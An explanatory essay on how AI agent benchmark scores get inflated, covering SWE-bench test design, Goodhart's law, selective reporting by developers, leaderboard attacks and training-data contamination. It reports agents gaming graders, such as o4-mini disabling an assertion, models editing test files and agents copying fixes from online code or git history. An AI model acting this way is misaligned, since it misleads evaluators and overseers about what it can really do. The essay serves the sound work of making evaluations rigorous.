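# Benchmark gaming in AI agent evaluations, and whether checklists prevent it

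## How a benchmark score can rise without the ability it is meant to measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and people use it to compare AI systems. Benchmark gaming is raising a benchmark score, intentionally or not, by means that do not reflect the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Many current benchmarks test agents, which are AI models that work through a task over many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser. Because agents can run programs, search files and go online, they have many more ways to get a high score than a model answering multiple-choice questions, including some that avoid doing the task as intended.

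Scores also matter outside research. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company used the software benchmark SWE-bench to help judge how far its models could act on their own, a risk it tracks. An inflated score would overstate that risk and a deflated one would hide it.

### One repair task from start to score

SWE-bench asks an agent to fix real bugs in real programs. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) to 12 popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They kept the accepted pull requests that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 tasks. In 2024 OpenAI and the benchmark's makers released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks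 that software developers had screened by hand.

One of the 500 tasks comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reports that the function kernS crashes on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" because the code uses a variable before giving it a value. The agent receives this report and the whole codebase from before the fix, but not the tests. It works in an environment, a machine set up with the code and its supporting software. The model runs within a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, instructions and memory. To compare models, SWE-bench uses a simple scaffold called mini-SWE-agent, which offers a command line and a loop. The agent reads files, perhaps reproduces the crash, edits some lines and stops. The record of its edits is called the patch.

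The harness is the software that sets up the tasks, runs the agent and collects the scores. In the procedure Jimenez and colleagues describe, it resets the code to its starting state, installs the project, adds the hidden tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. If the patch does not apply, the harness tries to repair its formatting. If it still does not apply, the patch scores zero.

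The grader, the part of the harness that decides whether the agent did the task, then reads the test log for the results of two groups of tests. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. For kernS, the new test checks that the function returns the right expression for the text in the bug report. The PASS_TO_PASS tests already passed on the old code and check that the agent's changes haven't broken anything else. The median task has one FAIL_TO_PASS test and 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests. The agent's code must pass every test, and a missing result counts as a failure. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes the same all-or-nothing rule in the current official evaluation service.

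A leaderboard, or public ranking, lists the pass rate, which is the share of tasks that pass. This rate depends heavily on the scaffold as well as the model. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that GPT-4o's score rose from 23% to 33.2% with a different scaffold. They also measured 33% for a DeepSeek model, while DeepSeek had reported 57.6% using different tooling. The leaderboard's maintainers warn that even results from two major versions of the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, are not necessarily comparable.

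### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The general principle comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to target whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, especially for the measures the banks had targeted. The economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In a later account, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he called this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation, and cited a 1984 reprint, *Problems of Monetary Management*, for the quotation.

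The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997, online 2009), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Neither sentence explains why the measure fails. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, which often occur together.

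**Regressional Goodhart** is the mildest. A score mixes ability with noise, such as a lucky guess or a lucky draw of tasks, so anyone who picks the highest score picks partly for luck. Suppose that score = ability + noise, that both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, and that the noise is independent of ability and averages zero. Let m be the mean, Va the variance of ability across agents and Vn the variance of the noise. The expected ability of an agent with score u is then

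m + (u − m) · Va / (Va + Vn).

The variance of scores is Va + Vn, where Va is the variance of ability and Vn is the variance of noise. Only Va comes from ability, so by ordinary regression, expected ability rises by Va / (Va + Vn) points for each extra point of score. With a mean of 50 and equal variances, this fraction is one half, and a score of 60 implies an expected ability of 55. If the noise had only a ninth of the variance of ability, the same score would imply an expected ability of 59.

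*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to deal with, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it using the formula above. If all the agents face the same noise, the top scorer is still the most likely to be the best, but its lead is smaller than it looks.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of pushing up a measure depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur. When the distribution of gaps has a long tail, unlike a bell curve, pushing the measure up can harm the goal. A loophole that passes every task on a benchmark would create a gap of up to 100 points between score and ability. When gaps that large occur, the agents at the top of a leaderboard may be the least capable.

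**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when a measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extreme. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads low once the wind is stronger than the instrument can withstand. Something similar seems to have happened with SWE-bench Verified. The best score rose slowly from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know what caused the remaining failures.

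OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500. If no agent could pass the flawed tasks honestly, the highest score possible through skill alone would be about 84%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and every frontier model the company probed could reproduce some details of the original issue reports or fixes. A rise from 20% to 40% had probably reflected better debugging, but OpenAI judged that gains near the top increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, and stopped reporting the score.

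**Causal Goodhart** occurs when someone changes a measure, or something that affects it, without affecting the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who drills pupils in test-taking, and a cruder one who alters the marks. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a machine learning example. If long answers tend to be better because informative answers are longer, a system that learns to write at length will score higher without being more informative. The same can happen with scaffolds in software repair. Brand and Denain point out that a scaffold tuned to SWE-bench Verified may not help on other code, so the tuning can raise the score without improving general skill.

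**Adversarial Goodhart** requires a second party with aims of its own. The standard illustration is the cobra effect, named after a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India in which officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A developer who wants the top place on a leaderboard is in the breeders' position, and so is the agent. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes adversarial effects as unlikely in its 2022 experiments because the models were too weak to carry out such strategies.

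By 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had logged a clear case in which OpenAI's o4-mini was asked to fix a bug that made an assertion fail. (An assertion is a check that halts a program when something is wrong.) The bug report suggested removing some duplicate entries, but the model disabled the assertion instead, and the tests passed. This raises the score whether or not such a model has aims in any strong sense.

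### Task validity and outcome validity

Goodhart's law gives reasons to distrust a score, but finding the fault in a particular benchmark is easier with two terms from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025). A benchmark has task validity if an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability under test. It has outcome validity if the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. Task validity fails when an agent can complete the task without the ability, or has the ability but cannot complete the task. Outcome validity fails when the grader passes an incomplete task or fails a completed one.

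A shortcut undermines task validity by letting an agent pass without the ability the task is meant to measure. Every SWE-bench task is a bug that has already been fixed, so a repaired version of the library is available online. CAISI previously gave agents internet access during the test so they could install supporting software, and o3 used it to read newer versions of the code it was supposed to fix. If a copied patch fixes the bug, the grader is right to report success, but the agent has not shown that it can find a fix itself.

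Task validity also fails when a task is so unclear that even a skilled agent cannot tell what to do, which makes the score understate the agent's ability. When OpenAI screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks in 2024, at least one of three reviewers considered the issue report seriously underspecified in 38.3% of them.

Tests that are too strict undermine outcome validity by failing correct solutions, which lowers scores. In a task from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function named get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the issue report. An agent that writes a correct fix under any other name fails. Estimates of how common such defects are have changed considerably. Brand and Denain examined 40 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, found 14 of them invalid, and put the error rate for the whole benchmark at 5% to 10%. OpenAI's later audit, in which at least six engineers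 reviewed each task, implies a rate of about 16%. The research group Epoch AI, which published Brand and Denain's analysis, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Tests that are too lax are the failure that matters most for gaming. In the kernS task, the line that the original repair added to the tests checks only the expression in the bug report. A patch could pass that check by recognising the expression's text and returning the expected answer, leaving the fault in place for other inputs. OpenAI's reviewers gave these tests the best possible rating, but the rating concerned only whether the tests would reject a valid repair. Reviewers could note that tests were easy to game only in a free-text field.

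Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis by Yu and colleagues in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct patch. The benchmark's harness runs only the test files that the original fix changed, so a patch can break other code and still pass.

### Why the pass rate does not reveal the solve rate

The trouble with lax tests and shortcuts can be put in one line of algebra. Let P be the pass rate, the share of tasks that the grader marks as passed. Let s be the solve rate, the share that the agent passed by legitimate work. Call the remaining tasks unsolved, and let g be the share of those that pass anyway. Then

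P = s + (1 − s)g.

A leaderboard publishes P. That is one known number and two unknown ones, so a score of 60% fits any of these agents:

| Solve rate s | Share of unsolved tasks passed anyway, g | Pass rate P |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 60% |
| 50% | 20% | 60% |
| 20% | 50% | 60% |
| 0% | 60% | 60% |

More tasks or more runs would make P more precise without separating s from g. Rankings suffer too. An agent that solves 55% of tasks and games none scores 55%. A weaker one that solves 50% and gets a fifth of the rest past the grader scores 60%, and takes the higher place. (A correct repair that a strict test rejects adds nothing to P, so s itself can understate ability.)

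If P is the pass rate and g is the share of unsolved tasks that pass anyway, the solve rate is s = (P − g) / (1 − g). An easy first step in estimating g is to run a null agent, a trivial program that does nothing or gives empty answers. Because it solves nothing, its pass rate equals its g. On SWE-bench that should be zero, because Jimenez and colleagues kept only tasks with a test that fails until someone changes the code. But g depends on the agent as well as the grader, so the null agent's g can be too low for an agent like o4-mini, which can disable an assertion.

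To check whether a capable agent's score reflects its ability, somebody has to read the transcripts, which record everything the agent wrote and did, or grade its patches again with better tests. Even then, a model may reproduce a fix it remembers from training, and the transcript will look like good work.

### Cheating, by agents and by developers

CAISI's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it, so that the model solves the task in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". Under this definition, a model can cheat without breaking a stated rule, and evaluators don't have to establish what it understood.

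NIST's companion page, *Background*, explains that a score won through a loophole may not carry over to real work, and that it penalises models that keep closer to the intent of their instructions. The page treats whether a model would knowingly defy its user as a separate question, which seems right, since a model can distort a measurement without meaning to.

The definition requires a clear idea of what the evaluator wanted, and people disagree about that. Some bug reports in SWE-bench contain a suggested fix, which Aleithan and colleagues called a "solution leak". Brand and Denain reply that real bug reports often include suggestions, so an agent that uses one is doing the job as it exists. Both positions are reasonable, and they imply different solve rates for the same agent.

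A related term, reward hacking, describes an agent pursuing a high score in a way its designers did not intend. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from numerical rewards. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov call a stand-in reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They prove that an imperfect stand-in almost never meets this standard when all random strategies are open to the agent. A stand-in can meet it when the agent has only a limited set of strategies, which gives designers a reason to restrict what an agent can reach during a test.

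Within a single task, an agent can game a benchmark in three main ways:

- Solution contamination: the agent gets information that reveals the answer, from its training data or during the test. Reading the repaired library online is an example. CAISI uses the term more narrowly, for information that arrives during the test, and speaks of training data contamination for the rest.
- Grader gaming: the agent submits work that satisfies the grader without doing the task, as o4-mini did when it disabled the assertion.
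- Evaluator tampering: the agent changes the files, programs or records from which the harness reads its score. CAISI saw several models edit the test files on SWE-bench Verified. It did them no good, because the scoring system restores those files before grading.

Developers can raise a score before the agent starts or after the results come in. They can unintentionally include a benchmark's solutions in the training data, or tune the scaffold to one benchmark. Some scaffolds write several patches for each task and submit the one that looks best. This costs more and makes the score a weaker guide to what a customer will get from a single attempt; Brand and Denain advise looking at the single-attempt score. A developer can also run the whole benchmark several times and publish the highest result. Noise then raises the published score, even though no agent has misbehaved and every test may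 be sound.

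## Repeated submissions and selective reporting by developers

How much a developer gains by publishing only the best of several results depends on how many tasks the benchmark has, how many results there are to choose from, and how similar they are.

### How far the best of several results overstates ability

Suppose an agent passes a share p of all tasks of a certain kind, and a benchmark contains n of them. Chance then moves the score up or down with a standard error (the typical size of the error) of

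√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error for a pass rate of 50% on 500 tasks is √(0.25/500), or about 2.2 percentage points. If a developer tests ten variants of an agent, all with a true pass rate of 50% and independent chance errors, the highest score will be on average 1.54 standard errors above 50%, or about 53.4%. Publishing that score would overstate the agent's ability by an average of 3.4 points.

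The table gives the average excess, in percentage points, for equally good variants with independent errors and a true pass rate of 50%.

| Variants tried | 500 tasks | 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.3 |

At a pass rate of 80%, reporting the best of ten submissions on 500 tasks would raise the score by about 2.8 points. That is almost half of the six-point rise in the top score on SWE-bench Verified in the six months before February 2026.

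These figures are upper estimates, because variants of an agent normally attempt the same tasks. If a benchmark happens to contain many easy tasks, all ten variants score too high, and choosing the best one doesn't add to that error. If the chance errors of any two variants have a correlation of r, the gain from choosing is multiplied by √(1 − r). With r = 0.75, the best of ten gains 1.7 points instead of 3.4. With r = 1, every variant passes the same tasks, so the gain is zero. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) uses this kind of overlap to explain why repeated testing has done less harm in machine learning than theory predicts.

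Real variants also differ in ability, so the one with the highest score is often a better one. The formula for regressional Goodhart then gives how much of its lead reflects ability.

### The random-guess attack and the Ladder

A participant can gain much more by using each score to plan the next submission. Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrated this in *The Ladder* with an attack that involves no machine learning.

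They consider Kaggle, a website that runs prediction competitions. Participants receive the test items without the correct answers, called labels, and submit a list of predicted labels. Kaggle uses some of the items for a public leaderboard during the competition and the rest for a private ranking that decides the winner. Suppose every label is 0 or 1, and n labels count towards the public score.

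The attacker submits k lists of randomly guessed zeros and ones. Each list matches about half of the hidden labels behind the public score, but by chance some match slightly more than half and others slightly less. The attacker swaps the zeros and ones in every list that scored below half, which moves it above half, and then combines all k lists by majority vote on each item.

The vote works because small advantages add up. A random list misses one half by about 0.4/√n on average, so after the swaps each list is right on a given public item with a probability of about 0.5 + 0.4/√n. Across k lists the expected lead of the correct answer grows in proportion to k, while the random scatter in the vote grows only with √k. When k is much smaller than n, the majority is therefore right on a share of the public labels of about

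0.5 + 0.32√(k/n).

With 4,000 public labels and 400 submissions, the score reaches 60%. On new labels it stays at 50%, because the guesses there are still random.

Blum and Hardt discard the lists that score below half instead of swapping them, which still gives growth proportional to √(k/n), but with a smaller constant. They tried the attack on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of them public. The public score became more misleading as submissions accumulated, while the score on the other 8,000 labels stayed near one half. Kaggle's rounding of scores to five decimal places was no defence, because rounding starts to hide the useful differences only at about 1/√n, or 0.016 for 4,000 labels.

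The Ladder, a proposed defence, reveals less information. It shows a participant a new score only if the submission beats that participant's previous best by a set margin, and it rounds the score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best score. The attacker can no longer distinguish a list that scores slightly above half from one that scores slightly below. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, the displayed score can rise by the margin only a limited number of times, however many submissions arrive.

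Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error grows at most in proportion to (log(k)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of public labels. Under Kaggle's method, the attack can produce an error proportional to √(k/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the Kaggle figure by ten and the Ladder figure by about 1.3. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than an error proportional to √(log(k)/n), so repeated use will always leave some error.

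A fixed margin is difficult to choose in advance, so they also give a version that sets the margin automatically. It requires a new submission to beat the best so far by at least one standard error of the difference between the two. When they applied this version to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle photo competition, the rankings hardly changed, which suggests that it does little harm to honest participants.

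The Ladder assumes that each participant has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. If someone had 30 accounts, the test set would need to be about 30 times as large.

### Baidu and the ImageNet challenge

The ImageNet challenge tested how well programs could recognise objects in photographs. Its organisers kept the test labels on a server that allowed each group two evaluations a week. On 19 May 2015, they announced that one group had got round this limit by creating several accounts (ImageNet, 2015). The group, a team at the Chinese technology company Baidu, had used at least 30 accounts.

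ImageNet named Baidu in a second notice on 2 June and reported that the team had submitted at least 200 times between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 times in five days in March. The rule allowed about 48 submissions over that period.

Baidu had announced a record error rate of 4.58%, against 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft (The Register, 2015). The test set had 100,000 images, so the standard error of a result near 4.6% is about 0.07 points. The best of 200 equally good systems with independent errors would gain about 0.18 points by chance, slightly less than Baidu's lead over Google. Because all the systems classified the same images, the actual gain from picking the best was probably much smaller.

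The organisers called this advantage "small but potentially significant". They also objected that the team could have used test results to decide which methods to develop further, a benefit that the calculation above leaves out. They told the team that its results were not directly comparable with other groups' and asked it not to submit for 12 months.

The team leader, Ren Wu, apologised to the ImageNet community for what Wu called a mistake. Baidu then held an internal inquiry and dismissed Wu. Wu told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules and called the allegation of cheating "completely baseless".

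### Evidence that ordinary reuse does little harm

Researchers had been testing new models on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images for almost a decade, and many adjusted their models after seeing the results. If this had inflated the scores, the models should do worse on new images of the same kind. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 such images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. They repeated the original procedures as closely as they could, using the same sources and giving the labellers the same instructions.

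Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new test images than on the old ones for ImageNet, and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10. Sampling error was about one point, too small to explain the drop. The remaining possible explanations were that researchers had fitted their models to the old test images or that the new images were harder.

Later models generally lost the least accuracy on the new tests, although they came after more rounds of tuning and should have lost the most if tuning was to blame. AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% on the original ImageNet test to 44.0% on the new one, while the top model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Each extra point on the original test went with 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet, and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they built a test set from only the easiest of their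 candidate images, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels.

This is good evidence that the progress was real, but every model's score could still be inflated by the same amount, which would leave the ranking unchanged. Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner comparison because the site normally splits test items into public and private sets at random. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

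"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" focuses on 34 Kaggle competitions scored by simple accuracy. In most of these, the average gap between public and private scores was under two percentage points, and the public average was higher about as often as the private one. Five competitions had larger gaps. One of them had public and private test items that were not comparable, three had very few test items, and one had data from only seven people.

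The top 10% of submissions, which participants had presumably tuned the most, showed signs of overfitting, but the effect was typically below one point. One competition drew about 35,000 submissions without a large effect. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, reports that its writers were "deeply surprised" by the results from ImageNet and Kaggle.

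Several factors may explain the gap between these findings and the random-guess attack. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who ask only whether a new model clearly beats their last one are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves. They also noticed that the leading entries in the photo competition got roughly the same items wrong. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), a paper on AI agents that do machine learning research, cites a 2019 result that test reuse can cause less bias when each item has many possible labels.

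The same paper discusses a proposal by Arora and Zhang to measure overfitting by how much information it takes to describe a model to an expert who has never seen the test results. If a short description suffices, the model cannot contain much that its developers learned from the test set. A majority vote over 400 random lists would need a very long description.

The Kaggle findings can't be applied directly to agents. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test items to protect against this kind of overfitting, and agent benchmarks typically have a few hundred. Kaggle also ranks the winners on private items, and participants usually don't have to publish anything before that ranking. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that tuning on the test set is common, but that no earlier study had isolated its effect when developers do it for every model in a comparison.

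### Private variants at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks AI models by visitors' votes, so it has no fixed test set to overfit. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operators convert the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model i a strength πi and sets the probability that i beats j at πi / (πi + πj). On the leaderboard's scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of votes, and an 11-point lead to about 52%.

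In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million of these contests. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. The study found that some developers had tested several unreleased variants at once and could withhold the scores of all but one. By its count, Meta tested 27 private variants between January and March 2025 and Google tested 10, while academic laboratories tested none. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for vision. According to the conference abstract, one developer published a single model after 27 private tests, and it appeared in second place.

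Meta submitted its variants just before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. The version on the leaderboard, labelled "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", differed from the one that people could download. After the leaderboard's operators published more than 2,000 of its contests, The Decoder (2025) noted that its answers were longer, had more formatting and often contained emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

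Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules didn't forbid customised models, and that Meta had used the word "experimental". But Meta hadn't said that the result didn't apply to the freely available model. When the operators tested that model too, it ranked much lower, in 32nd place according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

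Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree about how many points a developer can gain by choosing among private variants. The simulations by Singh and colleagues do not settle the question, because their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that such figures depend on how much variation the researchers assume. LMArena's own simulation put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

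The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, separates luck from real differences between variants. The gain from luck grows with √(log(M)/n), where M is the number of variants and n is the number of votes for each, and it disappears as new votes come in after release. If one variant is truly better, they see nothing wrong with finding it.

Singh and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the live leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. LMArena answered that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who can publish the higher score and withhold the lower one can still gain a better rank from that noise, at least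 until enough new votes arrive.

New votes cannot correct for a variant that suits voters' tastes but is no more useful in other ways. If people prefer long answers with emoticons, a model that writes them will keep its lead. LMArena maintains that any sizeable gain must come from "substantial model improvements", but this is true only if the leaderboard's readers want to measure voters' preferences. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, complained that the operators' first reply did not address selection. He argued that if developers can test dozens of models and hide the poor results, the leaderboard encourages gaming and the public loses useful information.

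### Who receives the Arena's data

Each private variant also brings its developer more of the visitors' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. LMArena disputed an earlier figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9%. Most of this disagreement comes from the definition of "open". Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, which brings the total for the two groups to 38.6%.

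The prompts are valuable because many are repeated. About 7.3% of those submitted in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To see what a developer could gain from training on them, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model with different shares of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
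|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on the prompts more than doubled the win rate on ArenaHard but left the general knowledge score about the same, with no improvement. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI model as the judge instead of human votes, so the result does not show a gain on the Arena itself. The objection limits what the experiment proves about rank, but it does not affect the finding that only one of the two scores rose.

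Singh and colleagues recommended requiring developers to publish every score and limiting them to a few variants at a time, perhaps three. Arena has not adopted the first proposal. Under its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may still test several variants privately and keep the results private, but Arena marks a score as preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes after release. Under a policy updated in April 2026, a developer must also confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. This policy addresses the Llama 4 substitution but still lets developers choose among the variants they tested.

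### Retries, cost and settings in agent evaluations

Agents give developers another way to use repeated attempts, because the scaffold can make them inside a single run. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability q, and the attempts are independent, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − q)^k.

If each attempt succeeds with probability q = 30% and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 83%. Real gains are smaller, since an agent that fails a task once tends to fail it again. The scaffold also needs a way to recognise a successful attempt, and programming tasks often include example tests it can use for this.

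Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, used this to check whether elaborate scaffolds were as good as they looked. They took three published agents that debug their own code, reflect on their errors or explore alternative solutions, and ran them on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. For comparison they built very simple agents:

- "Retry" calls the same model up to five times, until its code passes the example tests.
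- "Warming" does the same but makes the model's output a little more random each time.
- "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones after each failure.

Kapoor and colleagues ran each agent five times and found no significant difference in accuracy between warming, a plain retrying baseline, and the best of the elaborate agents. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times as much. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that planning and reflection may still help on harder problems. But the agents' high scores on HumanEval were not evidence that either technique helped, because nobody had compared the agents with plain retrying.

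Retrying is not cheating if the agent's users could do the same, but it makes comparisons misleading when one developer pays for many attempts and another pays for one. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend publishing cost next to accuracy. On HotPotQA, a question-answering benchmark, they cut the running cost of a GPT-3.5 system by 53% at similar accuracy, an improvement that would not appear on a leaderboard that lists only accuracy.

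Cost also makes selective reporting hard to detect. One run of the agent SWE-agent on the full SWE-bench, with a limit of $4 per task, could cost over $8,000, so few developers repeat their runs or publish margins of error. When Kapoor and colleagues repeated published evaluations five times each, many published scores were higher than all five repeats. A score from one ordinary run under the same conditions would be that high only one time in six. Selective reporting is a likely reason, though bugs and differences in set-up could also contribute. Some published scores for baselines, the weaker systems that a new agent is supposed to beat, were lower than all five repeats.

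They found that the developers of LATS and of STeP, an agent for using websites, had each counted some failed tasks as successes and left out a few tasks. The order of the tasks can also affect scores. WebArena, a benchmark of 812 web tasks, includes a copy of the discussion site Reddit that limits how often an agent can post, so posting tasks are more likely to fail when they come one after another.

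Brand and Denain found that changing the scaffold can move a model's score on SWE-bench Verified by about ten points. That is three times the average gain from picking the best of ten equally good variants, and larger than any of the chance gains calculated above. A developer can try several scaffolds, spending limits and numbers of attempts, then publish the combination that scores highest on the benchmark's own tasks.

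The usual protection is a held-out set, meaning tasks that developers cannot see or tune on. Kapoor and colleagues looked for one in 17 agent benchmarks and counted a benchmark as adequate even if its makers only planned to add suitable tasks. Five benchmarks met this standard, while seven had no held-out tasks and no stated plan to add any. WebArena was among the 12 that did not meet it. The top agent on WebArena, STeP, scored 35.8% after its developers had written in routines for the benchmark's own tasks.

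## Answers that reach the agent

Held-out tasks help only while the agent can't get their answers. On many benchmarks, the answer already exists as an accepted code change, a published walkthrough or a file on the test machine. The agent may have learned it in training, or may find it in the environment or online, or receive it from its scaffold.

### What models remember from training

Many model developers train on the public projects behind SWE-bench. When a model recalls a fix, the transcript usually shows no sign of it. OpenAI found an exception in GPT-5.2's reasoning on a task from the web framework Django. The model recalled that Django had added a parameter called edit_only around version 4.1. The hidden tests require this parameter, but it is not explicitly requested in the task description.

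OpenAI then searched for such memories across the whole benchmark. It had GPT-5 question three other models about each task over 15 turns, adjusting its approach to their replies. Because GPT-5 could see the official fix, a judging model checked in the strongest cases that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one fix after seeing only the task's ID number, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word. These models had clearly been trained on some of the solutions, but the test doesn't measure how often that knowledge helps in a normal run, without such prompting. OpenAI reports that models do better on problems they have seen, but gives no figure.

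Faulty tests make these memories more useful. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found tests that reject correct patches, not tests that accept wrong ones. Of the 138 tasks examined, 35.5% had tests that required one particular implementation, 18.8% had tests for features missing from the description, and 5.1% had other problems. In a SymPy task, for example, the description covers one fault in a function, but the tests cover three because the original change fixed all three. A model that fixes only the described fault fails, while one that remembers the original change can pass. OpenAI dropped the benchmark because tasks like this reward memory over skill.

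The remedy is to keep benchmarks out of the training data. Benchmark makers can put the files behind a password or add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find and remove every document containing it. Filters that look for matching text miss paraphrases. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on reworded test questions raised a fairly small model to the level of GPT-4. Only the developer can check whether the filtering worked. For a model with secret training data, *Benchmark Contamination* recommends that outside evaluators write "unknown".

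OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, because no model it probed could reproduce a complete fix from memory. It withdrew that advice later in 2026, after the best pass rate had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, many again because their tests are too strict. A repaired version with 642 tasks followed, but *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that wrong patches pass the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

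### Version history and leftover files

Most programmers keep their code in Git, a system that stores every change to a project along with a short description. To build a SWE-bench task, the makers copy a project and set it back to just before a bug was fixed. If they made the copy after the fix, its stored history can still contain the later changes, including the fix. An agent can then search the history for words from the bug report, find the fix and copy it without going online.

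Users of SWE-bench Verified caught agents searching the history in this way in 2025, according to NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI. CAISI reviewed its own logs and found that Claude Opus 4 had looked at later changes on some tasks, but never at the fix. The benchmark's maintainers have since removed later history from the environments they distribute.

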